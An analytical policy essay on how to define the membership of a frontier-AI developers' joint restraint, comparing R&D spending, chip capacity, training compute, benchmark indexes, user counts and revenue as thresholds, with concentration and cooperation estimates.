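Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, want to regulate companies rather than models. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They argue that the set of companies at the frontier and their spending change more slowly than the models do. A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking regulators already have tests for companies under common control. With so few developers at the frontier, the evasion would also be obvious. They estimate that there are five to ten such firms in the United States.

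The available figures suggest that this trigger would separate companies clearly. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's spending on research compute at $5 billion in 2024. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed $216 million and $141 million for later twelve-month periods when they went public. These figures exclude salaries and other research costs, but the gap between OpenAI and the other two is large. By contrast, the 10^25 test does not separate OpenAI from Z.ai, because both pass it.

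A spending trigger also covers work that a training threshold misses. Denain and Wu found that final training runs for released models made up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Developers that promised only to limit their final runs could therefore continue most of their research.

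The trigger's weakness is that outsiders can't see what a company plans to spend, and a conglomerate has some freedom in deciding which of its engineers work on broadly capable AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could combine tests, for instance by covering a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spends a certain amount each year.

Another way to measure a company is by the chips it can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

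| Developer | Capacity at the end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five developers have fairly similar computing capacity. If they were the whole market, their HHI would be about 2,200, compared with 2,000 for five equal firms. Whether the group should stop at five is less clear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes them as probably the developers with the most computing capacity, but Epoch began with American companies because its researchers know them better. It has not yet published comparable estimates for the leading Chinese developers and knows little about Microsoft's and Amazon's internal efforts. Without figures for the sixth and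 seventh companies, nobody can tell whether the fifth is well ahead of them.

Capacity can also move from one company to another by contract. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly half the capacity xAI was using at the end of 2025, although xAI was building more.

Epoch concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimates in the table add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. About 20 million had been sold by then, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. The five's share of the compute in operation is therefore between 38 and 51 percent.

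The chips outside the group matter because a large training run needs few of them. At 30 percent of peak speed, 60,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about nine weeks. That number of chips is a tenth of SpaceXAI's capacity and around 1 percent of the operating chips that the five do not use. With the chip prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume, the run would cost between $120 million and $560 million, a range that includes Z.ai's research compute budget for a year.

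Most of the other chips are already in use, for example to recommend videos or run open-weight models, and an outsider would have to find an owner willing to rent them. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. A restraint on large training runs would be much harder to undo if these companies agreed not to host a forbidden run. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not in the table of developers.

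### What operations measure and what they miss

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter, followed by tests of what a model can do. Compute figures are available while there is still time to stop a training run, whereas capability tests and user numbers come later. Using less compute generally makes a model worse, so a company can't easily stay under a threshold and keep all the benefits. A cloud provider can also verify how much compute a customer has used without learning the customer's secrets.

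Large training runs are also hard to hide. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that hardly any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to the government about it, because it might be caught. This argument is weaker for a private agreement, since misleading a rival may carry a smaller penalty than misleading a government. Members could make lying riskier by writing penalties and audits into the agreement.

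The main objection is that a given number of operations produces more capability each year. GPT-5 took about an eighth of Grok 4's estimated compute, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold over time, so that it still covers equally capable models. But a lower threshold brings in smaller companies, and falling costs are a reason to raise it. A single threshold can't keep both the level of danger it covers and the number of members constant.

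Distillation weakens the link further. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for the model, but that figure left out DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs helped train V3. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher model, failed attempts and abandoned versions, but exempt work that only makes a model safer.

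They also criticise the accounting guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would let developers leave out repeated computations and discarded branches. Developers who regulate themselves would choose both the threshold and the method of counting, and a method that leaves out more computation can loosen the threshold without changing the published number.

The third problem is compute spent after training. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from September 2024, gives better answers with more computing time per question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the threshold. And if models learn continuously while in use, it will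 be unclear when training ends.

These objections apply most strongly to using compute to identify dangerous models. They apply less to an agreement against very large training runs, because the number of operations directly measures what the agreement restricts. Under such an agreement, developers could still make progress by other means.

### How each line would serve a joint restraint

Suppose developers agree not to train any model above the compute threshold that defines their group. At 10^25, the group has twelve members, and under the simple model of repeated cooperation, each must value the next period at least 0.92 times as much as the current one. Several members, such as Inflection and Aramco, probably pose little threat to the agreement. DeepSeek and Moonshot are outside the group at 5 × 10^24, but they could cross the threshold by doubling their compute, which takes about five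 months at the industry's usual growth rate. The group is too large to sustain the agreement easily, yet it omits some of the developers most likely to undermine it. Disputes over membership are also likely because three companies are so close to the threshold.

At 10^26, xAI and Anthropic could sustain an agreement with a weight of only 0.50 if outsiders left it alone. But OpenAI could complete a run of that size in about three weeks with a tenth of its chips, and Google could probably do the same. An agreement without OpenAI and Google would have little chance of lasting. xAI also couldn't easily tell whether Anthropic belonged unless Anthropic disclosed how it had trained Claude Opus 4.

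A threshold at a tenth of the largest run gives a more sensible group of five, with a required weight of 0.80. But membership can change during the agreement, and a large secret run would leave the other members unsure where the threshold was.

The 10^26 threshold works better for defining the forbidden run, while computing capacity or research spending is a better basis for deciding who must sign. Present estimates of capacity again suggest at least five companies. If they weight the next quarter at 0.95 relative to the current one, they can tolerate a 16 percent chance of outside disruption each quarter, or about even odds over a year. Followers starting from 5 × 10^24 would need about 22 months to reach 10^26 at the usual growth rate, but less if they put most of their research budget into one run. A pause of six months or a year is therefore plausible among the five, especially with the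 cloud companies' help, but a three-year pause would need more members.

Compliance would be easiest to check at OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips from companies that can measure how much they use. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do much of their training on their own hardware, so the other members would have to send inspectors or trust the companies' own reports.

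## Counting by benchmark capability

Training compute is an unreliable guide to which companies have the best models. Epoch AI estimates in its May 2026 table of models that OpenAI used 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train GPT-4.5, which would put OpenAI above the American threshold alongside xAI. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2.5 with about a sixty-fifth as much compute. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores ten points higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch's capability index, which is more than OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

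Developers could therefore define the frontier market as the companies whose models score highest on benchmarks. They would first need a scale for comparing models. Two obvious candidates are Epoch's index and the one published by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

### How the indexes turn tests into one score

A single benchmark can't define the frontier group for long. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score close to the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by placing 41 benchmarks collected by Epoch AI, some much harder than others, on a common scale.

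The statistical model behind the ECI gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. If the slope is 0.2, a model 10 points more capable should score 88 percent, and one 25 points more capable should score 99 percent, where the benchmark hardly separates strong models. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark with a steeper slope will probably saturate sooner, because a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

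The models need not all take the same tests. Suppose models A and B score 50 and 88 percent on an easy benchmark, and models B and C score 50 and 88 percent on a hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, B is ten points above A, and C is ten points above B. C is therefore 20 points above A, although they have no test in common. On Epoch's scale, 20 points is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, which scores 130, and GPT-5 from August 2025, which scores 150.

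Google DeepMind funded the paper that sets out the method, and some of its safety researchers helped write it. Epoch has full rights over the index, but Google DeepMind's rivals might raise the connection if the index were used to decide who had to sign an agreement.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests that the company runs itself. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25 percent. According to Artificial Analysis, four tests count for 15 percent each. They cover long business projects, changes to open-source software, scientific computing, and factual knowledge, where models lose credit for made-up answers. Panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade the business test. Using mixed panels reduces bias toward any one model family, but all three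 companies would probably be members of the self-regulatory group.

Epoch and Artificial Analysis differ in an important way over how much each benchmark counts. Epoch infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results. Artificial Analysis's staff choose the weights, which helps them keep the index close to practical work, but they could also move a company across a cutoff by changing those weights.

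### A fixed score, a margin or a lag

A fixed-score rule covers every company whose best model reaches a stated score. A margin rule covers every company whose best model scores within a stated number of points of the leading model. A lag rule covers every company whose best model would have led the field at some point in a set period, such as the past six months.

Revising the scale affects these rules differently. If a revision lowers every model's score by ten points, a fixed threshold of 50 admits fewer companies, while a five-point margin admits the same ones. If a revision doubles every difference between models, the margin rule also admits fewer companies. Neither change affects the lag rule, because it depends only on which model outscored which, and when.

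A fixed score admits more companies as their models improve, much as a fixed compute threshold does. In August 2025, only OpenAI had reached 150 on Epoch's scale. Google had also reached it by the end of the year. By late May 2026, seven companies had, and an eighth, Z.ai, was 0.06 points short.

### Who was near the leader in May 2026

The table below lists each company's highest-scoring model in Epoch's data. The last column shows how long before 28 May 2026 another model first scored higher.

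| Company | Best scored model | ECI | Confidence interval | Points behind | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 155.79–167.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 154.43–164.92 | 2.72 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.18 | 153.09–164.09 | 3.17 | 3.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.11 | 151.48–163.68 | 4.24 | 3.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 154.28 | 147.97–160.74 | 5.07 | 3.7 |
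| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.60 | 148.44–159.28 | 7.75 | 6.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.16 | 147.01–159.05 | 9.19 | 7.7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.94 | 147.55–157.07 | 9.41 | 9.7 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | 147.44 | 143.57–154.27 | 11.91 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.46 | 143.27–152.46 | 12.89 | 13.4 |

A five-point margin includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. An eight-point margin adds xAI and Moonshot, and a ten-point margin adds Alibaba and Z.ai, for a total of eight. Five points is a poor cutoff because xAI misses it by only 0.07 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score. The next company scores well below xAI, so any margin between 5.1 and 7.7 points gives the same five companies, as does any lag between four and six months.

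Further down, the lag rule is more erratic. Alibaba and Z.ai are only 0.22 points apart, but their lags differ by two months. GPT-5 narrowly beat Z.ai's score in August 2025, and no model beat Alibaba's until GPT-5 Pro in October.

The confidence intervals suggest a larger group. The leader's interval begins at 155.79, and the intervals of all the first eight companies extend above that, while MiniMax's ends at 154.27. But overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. For each of the eight, the upper end of the interval is six to nine points above the score, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is shared. An error that raises all the scores together doesn't change the gaps between companies.

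Epoch has a better way to compare two models. It draws many random resamples of the benchmark results, refits the whole index to each, and compares the two models within each refit. It treats a follower as having plausibly caught up if the follower scores higher in at least 5 percent of the refits. Epoch found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months under this generous standard, compared with six when the follower's score simply had to be higher. An agreement with a lag rule would have to specify which standard applies.

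The table also has gaps, because Epoch scores only models with enough public benchmark results. It gives no score for any Xiaomi model, or for DeepSeek V4 Pro or Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which were both out by late May. DeepSeek's position in the table therefore reflects a model from December 2025. In April, Artificial Analysis placed Xiaomi's best model level with Kimi K2.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro two points lower. If Epoch's results were similar, Xiaomi and DeepSeek would both be about eight points behind the leader, and the count at that margin could be seven or eight instead of six.

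The EU's AI Act has a capability rule alongside its compute presumption. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is in effect a margin rule, but the Act doesn't state the margin. If only the top model counts as the most advanced and a match requires an equal score, only OpenAI qualified in May 2026. If overlapping confidence intervals are enough for a match, eight companies did. A regulator can decide case by case what counts as a match, but companies that have to agree on a list of members need a numerical margin.

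### The line at 50

Artificial Analysis has in effect tried out a fixed score as a threshold. In July, its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six labs had a model above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. The original two were Anthropic, whose best model scored 60, and OpenAI, which had reached 59 by July. Z.ai joined them in mid-June with 51. Between 8 and 16 July, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) joined with 54, Meta with 51 and Moonshot with 57.

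Google was not among the six. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro, second only to OpenAI's models in Epoch's May table, scored 46 in June. Raising the cutoff from 50 to 52 would have excluded Z.ai and Meta, and raising it to 55 would have excluded SpaceXAI as well.

Within a month, the 50-point threshold had become easier to cross. On 17 August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52. That model has 27 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 has 753 billion and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion, yet the two larger models scored only one point higher. Counting Alibaba and DeepSeek, at least eight labs had now passed 50.

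If Alibaba used as much training text as Meta did for Llama 3.1-405B, training a model of this size would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the European threshold. The model is small enough that Artificial Analysis ran it on a laptop in October. Alibaba also makes much larger models, so it may well belong in the group. But a far smaller company could afford a training run of this size, and a score of 52 would not show that the company could train a model near the frontier.

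### New tests, new members

The rise from two labs to six is partly due to how Artificial Analysis arrived at the starting figure of two. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed models from six labs scoring above 50 at the end of April: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. A copy of the ranking in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) shows at least eight labs above 50 on 7 June. Artificial Analysis released version 4.1 of the index nine days later, and when it rescored early June on that version, only two labs were above 50.

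Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced three tests with harder versions, dropped a saturated one and shifted weight toward agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. The models in the table below were the same in April and June.

| Model | Score in April | Score in June | Behind GPT-5.5 in April | Behind GPT-5.5 in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 60 | 55 | | |
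| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 57 | 46 | 3 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 54 | 43 | 6 | 12 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro (Xiaomi) | 54 | 42 | 6 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 52 | 44 | 8 | 11 |

A margin rule would not have solved the problem. On the April table's measure, four other companies had models within eight points of GPT-5.5, but in June none did. The order also changed, with DeepSeek moving from last to third, so a lag rule could have given different results too.

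If two models tie on one test and differ by 17 points on another, moving 10 percent of the total weight from the first test to the second widens the gap between their overall scores by 1.7 points. In April the three leading open-weight models trailed GPT-5.5 by 15 to 18 points on a test of agentic coding, so giving such tasks more weight was bound to hurt their standing. The change may be sound if agentic work is what matters, but it moved Moonshot and Xiaomi out of the group through no action of their own.

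Artificial Analysis revises the index often and used at least eight versions between January and November 2026. The first, version 4.0, cut the top score from 73 to 50, as the news site The Decoder reported at the time. No one would have qualified that day under a rule that required more than 50 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) described an August update as minor, with slightly higher scores and much the same ranking. GLM-5.2 had 51 points in July and 53 after the update, a change twice as large as its July lead over the 50-point threshold.

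Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs with their index scores, warns that differences between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models. New versions also leave some models temporarily without scores. On 2 November, six days after version 5 came out, only 15 of the 87 gallery models with a page at Artificial Analysis had a version 5 score. An agreement could avoid most of these problems by naming one version for its whole term. The tests would probably not all saturate within a term of six months or a year.

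### From seventh place to first

A company's rank on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index can change a lot within a year, as Google's did in 2026. Google led in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among labs, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. On 28 October it was first again, with Gemini 4 Carbon.

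The index changed in those eight weeks. Artificial Analysis released version 4.3, with a new test of business automation, in September, and version 5 the day before Google returned to the top. But Gemini 4 Carbon was also a new model, and it is hard to believe that Google, which has the second-largest computing capacity in Epoch's estimates, was ever really seventh in its ability to build models. The top of the ranking changed again on 17 November, when Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 in second place.

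The Artificial Analysis website, in a snapshot from early November, also ranked models by profession. Gemini 4 Carbon was not in that comparison. Among the other companies, a ten-point margin gives these groups:

| Field | Companies within ten points of the leader |
|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot, SpaceXAI |
| Strategy and operations | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot, SpaceXAI |
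| Law | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot |
| Health care | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot |
| Engineering | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |
| Economics | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta |

A general index can hide large differences between fields. Artificial Analysis, for example, scored SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 seven points below the leader in finance and 23 below in engineering. If developers wanted to hold back models that are good at breaking into computer systems, a general score could include a company that poses little risk in that field and miss a specialist that poses more. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for cyber skills, and Epoch has separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. Using one of these would match the group more closely to the restraint, though scores based on fewer tests are usually less certain.

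### Can the scores be trusted?

Developers can train for benchmarks, which is the most common complaint about them. Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, Moonshot and Z.ai were further behind in May than the table shows. Artificial Analysis has responded by keeping more of its test material secret. Private tests carried 20 percent of the weight in June and 40 percent in September, and version 5 is the first to use mostly private data.

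Secret tests work well against companies that want to look stronger than they are, but a joint restraint gives companies that would rather not be bound a reason to look weaker. They can score just below the threshold by releasing a weaker version or delaying a release, and secret tests don't prevent this. But looking weak drives away customers and investors, so for most companies the temptation is probably small unless the restraint is severe.

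A more serious problem is that the strongest models may not be available to test. Epoch acknowledges that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. In mid-June, Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points but was unavailable, and the best available model, Claude Opus 4.8, had 56. If qualifying required a score within ten points of the leader, Google's 46 would have qualified when compared with Opus 4.8 but not with Fable 5.

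Unreleased models can change the count even more. Suppose that in May 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model that scored three points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, a gain that would take less than three months at the pace of progress since GPT-5. The five-point margin measured from that model would include only OpenAI. The eight-point margin would include four companies instead of six, and the ten-point margin would include five instead of eight.

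The agreement could count only released models. That would usually be enough to identify the leaders, since a company with an outstanding secret model is likely to have a very good public one. But it would miss a laboratory that releases nothing, and it would give a poor estimate of how far behind the outsiders are. Outsiders need longer to reach the true frontier than the lag between public models suggests if the leaders are hiding progress, and less time if the outsiders are hiding their own.

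Finally, nobody can score a model before it exists, a point Heim and Koessler made in favour of compute thresholds. This rules out using scores to identify forbidden training runs, but it matters less for identifying companies, because a company's earlier models are evidence of what it can do next.

Google's fall and recovery show that the latest score alone is weak evidence of this kind. A rule could instead cover any company that came within the margin in the past twelve months. Google would then have remained a member throughout 2026. The rule would also keep some companies that had stopped competing, but for at most a year, whereas the European compute threshold still includes Inflection.

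### How long a group chosen by score could hold out

Suppose that in late May 2026 the companies within a chosen margin had agreed not to release anything more capable than the best model then on the market. A five-point margin would have given the agreement four members, who would have needed to value the next period at only 0.75 times the present one to sustain it. But the agreement would have had little protection from xAI, an outsider that was no further behind in months than Meta and had about 600,000 H100-equivalents of its own.

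A margin of six or seven points adds xAI to the group and raises the required weight to 0.80. The five members are also the five developers in Epoch's table of computing capacity. That match is partly due to Epoch's decision to start with American companies, but it still counts in the group's favour that its membership does not depend on a single measure. The nearest outsider, Moonshot, was more than six months behind, so the five might have expected a pause of about six months to hold.

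They would have been wrong, because seven weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 57 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index on which GPT-5.5 scored 55. Unless Moonshot's progress depended on what the five released in the meantime, the restraint would have failed in July. A lag measures how far behind a company's last model was, but the company may have a much better one nearly ready.

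An eight-point margin adds Moonshot, bringing the group to six companies. Six companies need a weight of at least 0.83, and with a weight of 0.95 they can tolerate a 12 percent chance of outside disruption in each period. Z.ai and DeepSeek still scored 53 in mid-August, so this group might have lasted through the summer. For a one-year pause, the lags in May already imply a group of nine, including MiniMax, and the example of Kimi K3 suggests that even nine could be too few.

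Capability scores are the easiest measure for outsiders to check. Anyone can test a released model, usually within days, so members would not have to open their records to one another as they would under a compute rule. They would still need a procedure for companies that score within about a point of the threshold. Members could detect a forbidden release just as easily, but a developer could hide a forbidden training run by keeping the model private, and Fudenberg and Koh's warning about hidden capabilities would then apply.

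## Counting by users and revenue

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, already singles out services by their number of users, which capability scores don't measure. Its strict tier covers services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in that tier. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reported that OpenAI had declared about 159 million monthly users over the six months to March.

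OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, public security, children and users' mental health, among other things. The law firm Slaughter and May adds that OpenAI must repeat the assessment before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

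### A chatbot classed as a search engine

The strict tier covers only search engines and online platforms such as social networks. The EU wrote the law before chatbots were common, so the Commission had to decide whether ChatGPT was either one. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT could do this once OpenAI gave it access to the web. The Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid service, and Search Engine Journal reports that it qualified as a search engine because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web.

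Classifying ChatGPT's search function took longer than counting its users. OpenAI had already reported 120.4 million EU users of the function in late 2025, when, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*, the Commission was still considering whether it was a separate service or part of a larger one. By the time the Commission made the designation, OpenAI's reported figure had risen by about a third.

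Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that even the figure of 159 million covers only people who use ChatGPT to search, a fraction of its European users. A joint restraint with a user threshold would need to define which uses count, or a company close to the threshold could choose a definition that exempts it.

### Assistants inside other products

People open ChatGPT on purpose, but someone who searches Google and reads the AI-written summary above the links has used a Google model, perhaps without meaning to. Whether that person counts as a user of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, depends on how "user" is defined, and the choice of definition could change Google's user count by hundreds of millions.

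Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption Snapshot, April 2026* (2026) put Google at 750 million monthly users in March and 1 billion in April. Counterpoint, a market research firm, thought the surge likely came from integrating Gemini into Google's search engine and Android phones. It is unlikely that 250 million people sought out a new assistant within a month.

One company's model can also run inside another company's product. Counterpoint notes that Apple is building the next version of Siri on Gemini, and that Apple has more than 2 billion devices. A rule could count Siri's users toward Apple, which runs the assistant, or Google, which built the model, or both. If the restraint is on building models, it makes sense to count them toward Google, but Apple may be the company that knows how many there are.

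The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest "gatekeeper" companies, has a category for such assistants. It lists virtual assistants among ten kinds of service, but the Commission has not designated any, according to Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*. In March, European broadcasters asked it to designate assistants including Siri without relying on user thresholds, as it had done when it designated Apple's tablet software. Developers could give themselves a similar power to admit a company that has few users but matters for other reasons. They would then have to argue about which companies matter, an argument that a numerical threshold is supposed to avoid.

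### Three companies or nine

The table below gives Counterpoint Research's global estimates for the first quarter of 2026, since global data is needed for a worldwide agreement. The user shares are calculated from Counterpoint's totals.

| Company | Monthly users (millions) | Share of users | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,000 | 24.6% | 1.4% |
| OpenAI | 900 | 22.2% | 29.0% |
| Google | 750 | 18.5% | 12.1% |
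| ByteDance | 300 | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| Alibaba | 300 | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Baidu | 200 | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek | 140 | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Tencent | 114 | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Microsoft | 100 | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 66 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Anthropic | 65 | 1.6% | 31.4% |
| Perplexity | 45 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Others | 80 | 2.0% | 4.8% |

A threshold of 500 million users admits three companies: Meta, OpenAI and Google. A threshold of 100 million admits nine, although Microsoft is exactly at the threshold. It would have to fall to 65 million to include both Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

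The group of three is unusually stable, since any threshold above 300 million and up to 750 million users gives the same companies. The gap between third and fourth place had widened by April, when Meta had 1.2 billion users, OpenAI and Google had 1 billion each, and ByteDance was fourth with 345 million. If developers copied the DSA and set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, or a little over 800 million, only Meta and OpenAI would have qualified in the first quarter, and Google would have joined them in April.

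These estimates are rough. The user figures in the table add up to 4.06 billion, but Counterpoint's commentary puts the total at just over 3.8 billion. OpenAI disclosed 159 million search users in Europe, which would be about 18 percent of the 900 million users the table lists for it. That share is plausible but can't confirm the worldwide figure. Still, an error of 30 percent in any one company's figure would not change which companies are in the group of three, or lift Anthropic to 100 million.

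### Who earns the money

The ranking by revenue is very different, with Meta falling from first by users to a tie for eighth. Counterpoint estimates that AI providers earned about $20.7 billion in the quarter, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together earned 60 percent of that. A minimum share of 10 percent would include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lowering it to 5 percent would add Microsoft, and lowering it to 1 percent would bring the total to ten companies.

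The difference comes from what each user pays. Anthropic earned about $33 a month per user, OpenAI $2.20 and Meta about 10 cents. (Counterpoint's commentary gives $16.20 for Anthropic, but 31.4 percent of $20.7 billion, spread over 65 million users and three months, comes to $33.) Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is less certain than the lead both have over everyone else, because if Counterpoint overestimated Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, OpenAI was first.

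On the same figures, the market is more concentrated by revenue than by users. By users, the squared shares of Meta, OpenAI and Google add up to about 1,440, and the nine other named companies add 165, for an HHI of about 1,605. By revenue, the HHI is about 2,075, of which Anthropic and OpenAI contribute 1,827. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is about six by users and five by revenue.

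The HHI threshold that US competition authorities use for mergers falls between these two results. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the 2010 merger guidelines presumed a merger illegal if it left the HHI above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200. The 2023 guidelines lowered these figures to 1,800 and 100. After the change of president, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson announced in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines were still in effect. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* reported this with disapproval.

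Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the strongest AI developers, wanted to merge. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares. By users, the increase would be 71 points, leaving the HHI at 1,676, so the presumption would not apply and the merger would look harmless. By revenue, the increase would be 1,821 points and the HHI would reach almost 3,900, so the merger would look plainly anticompetitive.

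If Anthropic's true revenue were a third lower than Counterpoint's estimate, the revenue HHI would still be about 1,900. But the 1,800 threshold is for judging mergers, and exceeding it doesn't mean that the companies could maintain a joint restraint. The HHI also can't show which outsiders would undermine it.

User shares also count many people more than once, because many people use more than one assistant. The 4.06 billion users in the table would be about half of humanity if each were a different person, but someone who uses ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's assistant is counted three times. Someone who asks Meta's assistant one question a month also counts as much as someone who works with Claude all day.

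Suppose 100 people use assistant A for nearly everything, and 50 of them also try assistant B once a month. A has 67 percent of the market by users and B has 33 percent, but A may have 99 percent by questions asked. Counting occasional users the same as regular ones can therefore make a market look less concentrated than it is.

This double counting affects shares and the HHI more than it affects a fixed threshold, because a company with 100 million users has that many whether or not they also use another assistant. The overlap also means that a company that holds back under a restraint may lose business quickly, since people who already have a second assistant can switch to it immediately if the first one becomes worse.

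### California's $500 million test

California first selects developers by computing power, then narrows the group by revenue. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a developer above the state's compute threshold counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers. Smaller ones must still publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

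The test counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, so Meta's advertising sales alone would meet it. By public estimates, the test currently exempts none of the developers that appear to have crossed the compute threshold. These are xAI, OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic, and all three have revenue well above $500 million a year.

Counting by users and revenue could leave out start-ups that have plenty of investment but few sales. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, says in the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that a few PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, a training run above California's compute threshold might cost as little as $120 million. A small company could therefore train a very large model before it had anything to sell.

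a16z, which invests in such companies, regards their release as an advantage of the revenue test. In its view, revenue shows that a product has reached real users, and a company with substantial revenue can afford lawyers. That is a reasonable argument about the burden of paperwork. For a restraint on training large models, however, the exemption would release a company that could break the restraint on its own.

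a16z also worries that the test will catch start-ups too soon, citing a company that reached an annual run rate of $500 million in about 15 months. A run rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If the company's sales grew steadily from zero, it would have earned only about $310 million in those 15 months, so it would not yet have met California's test.

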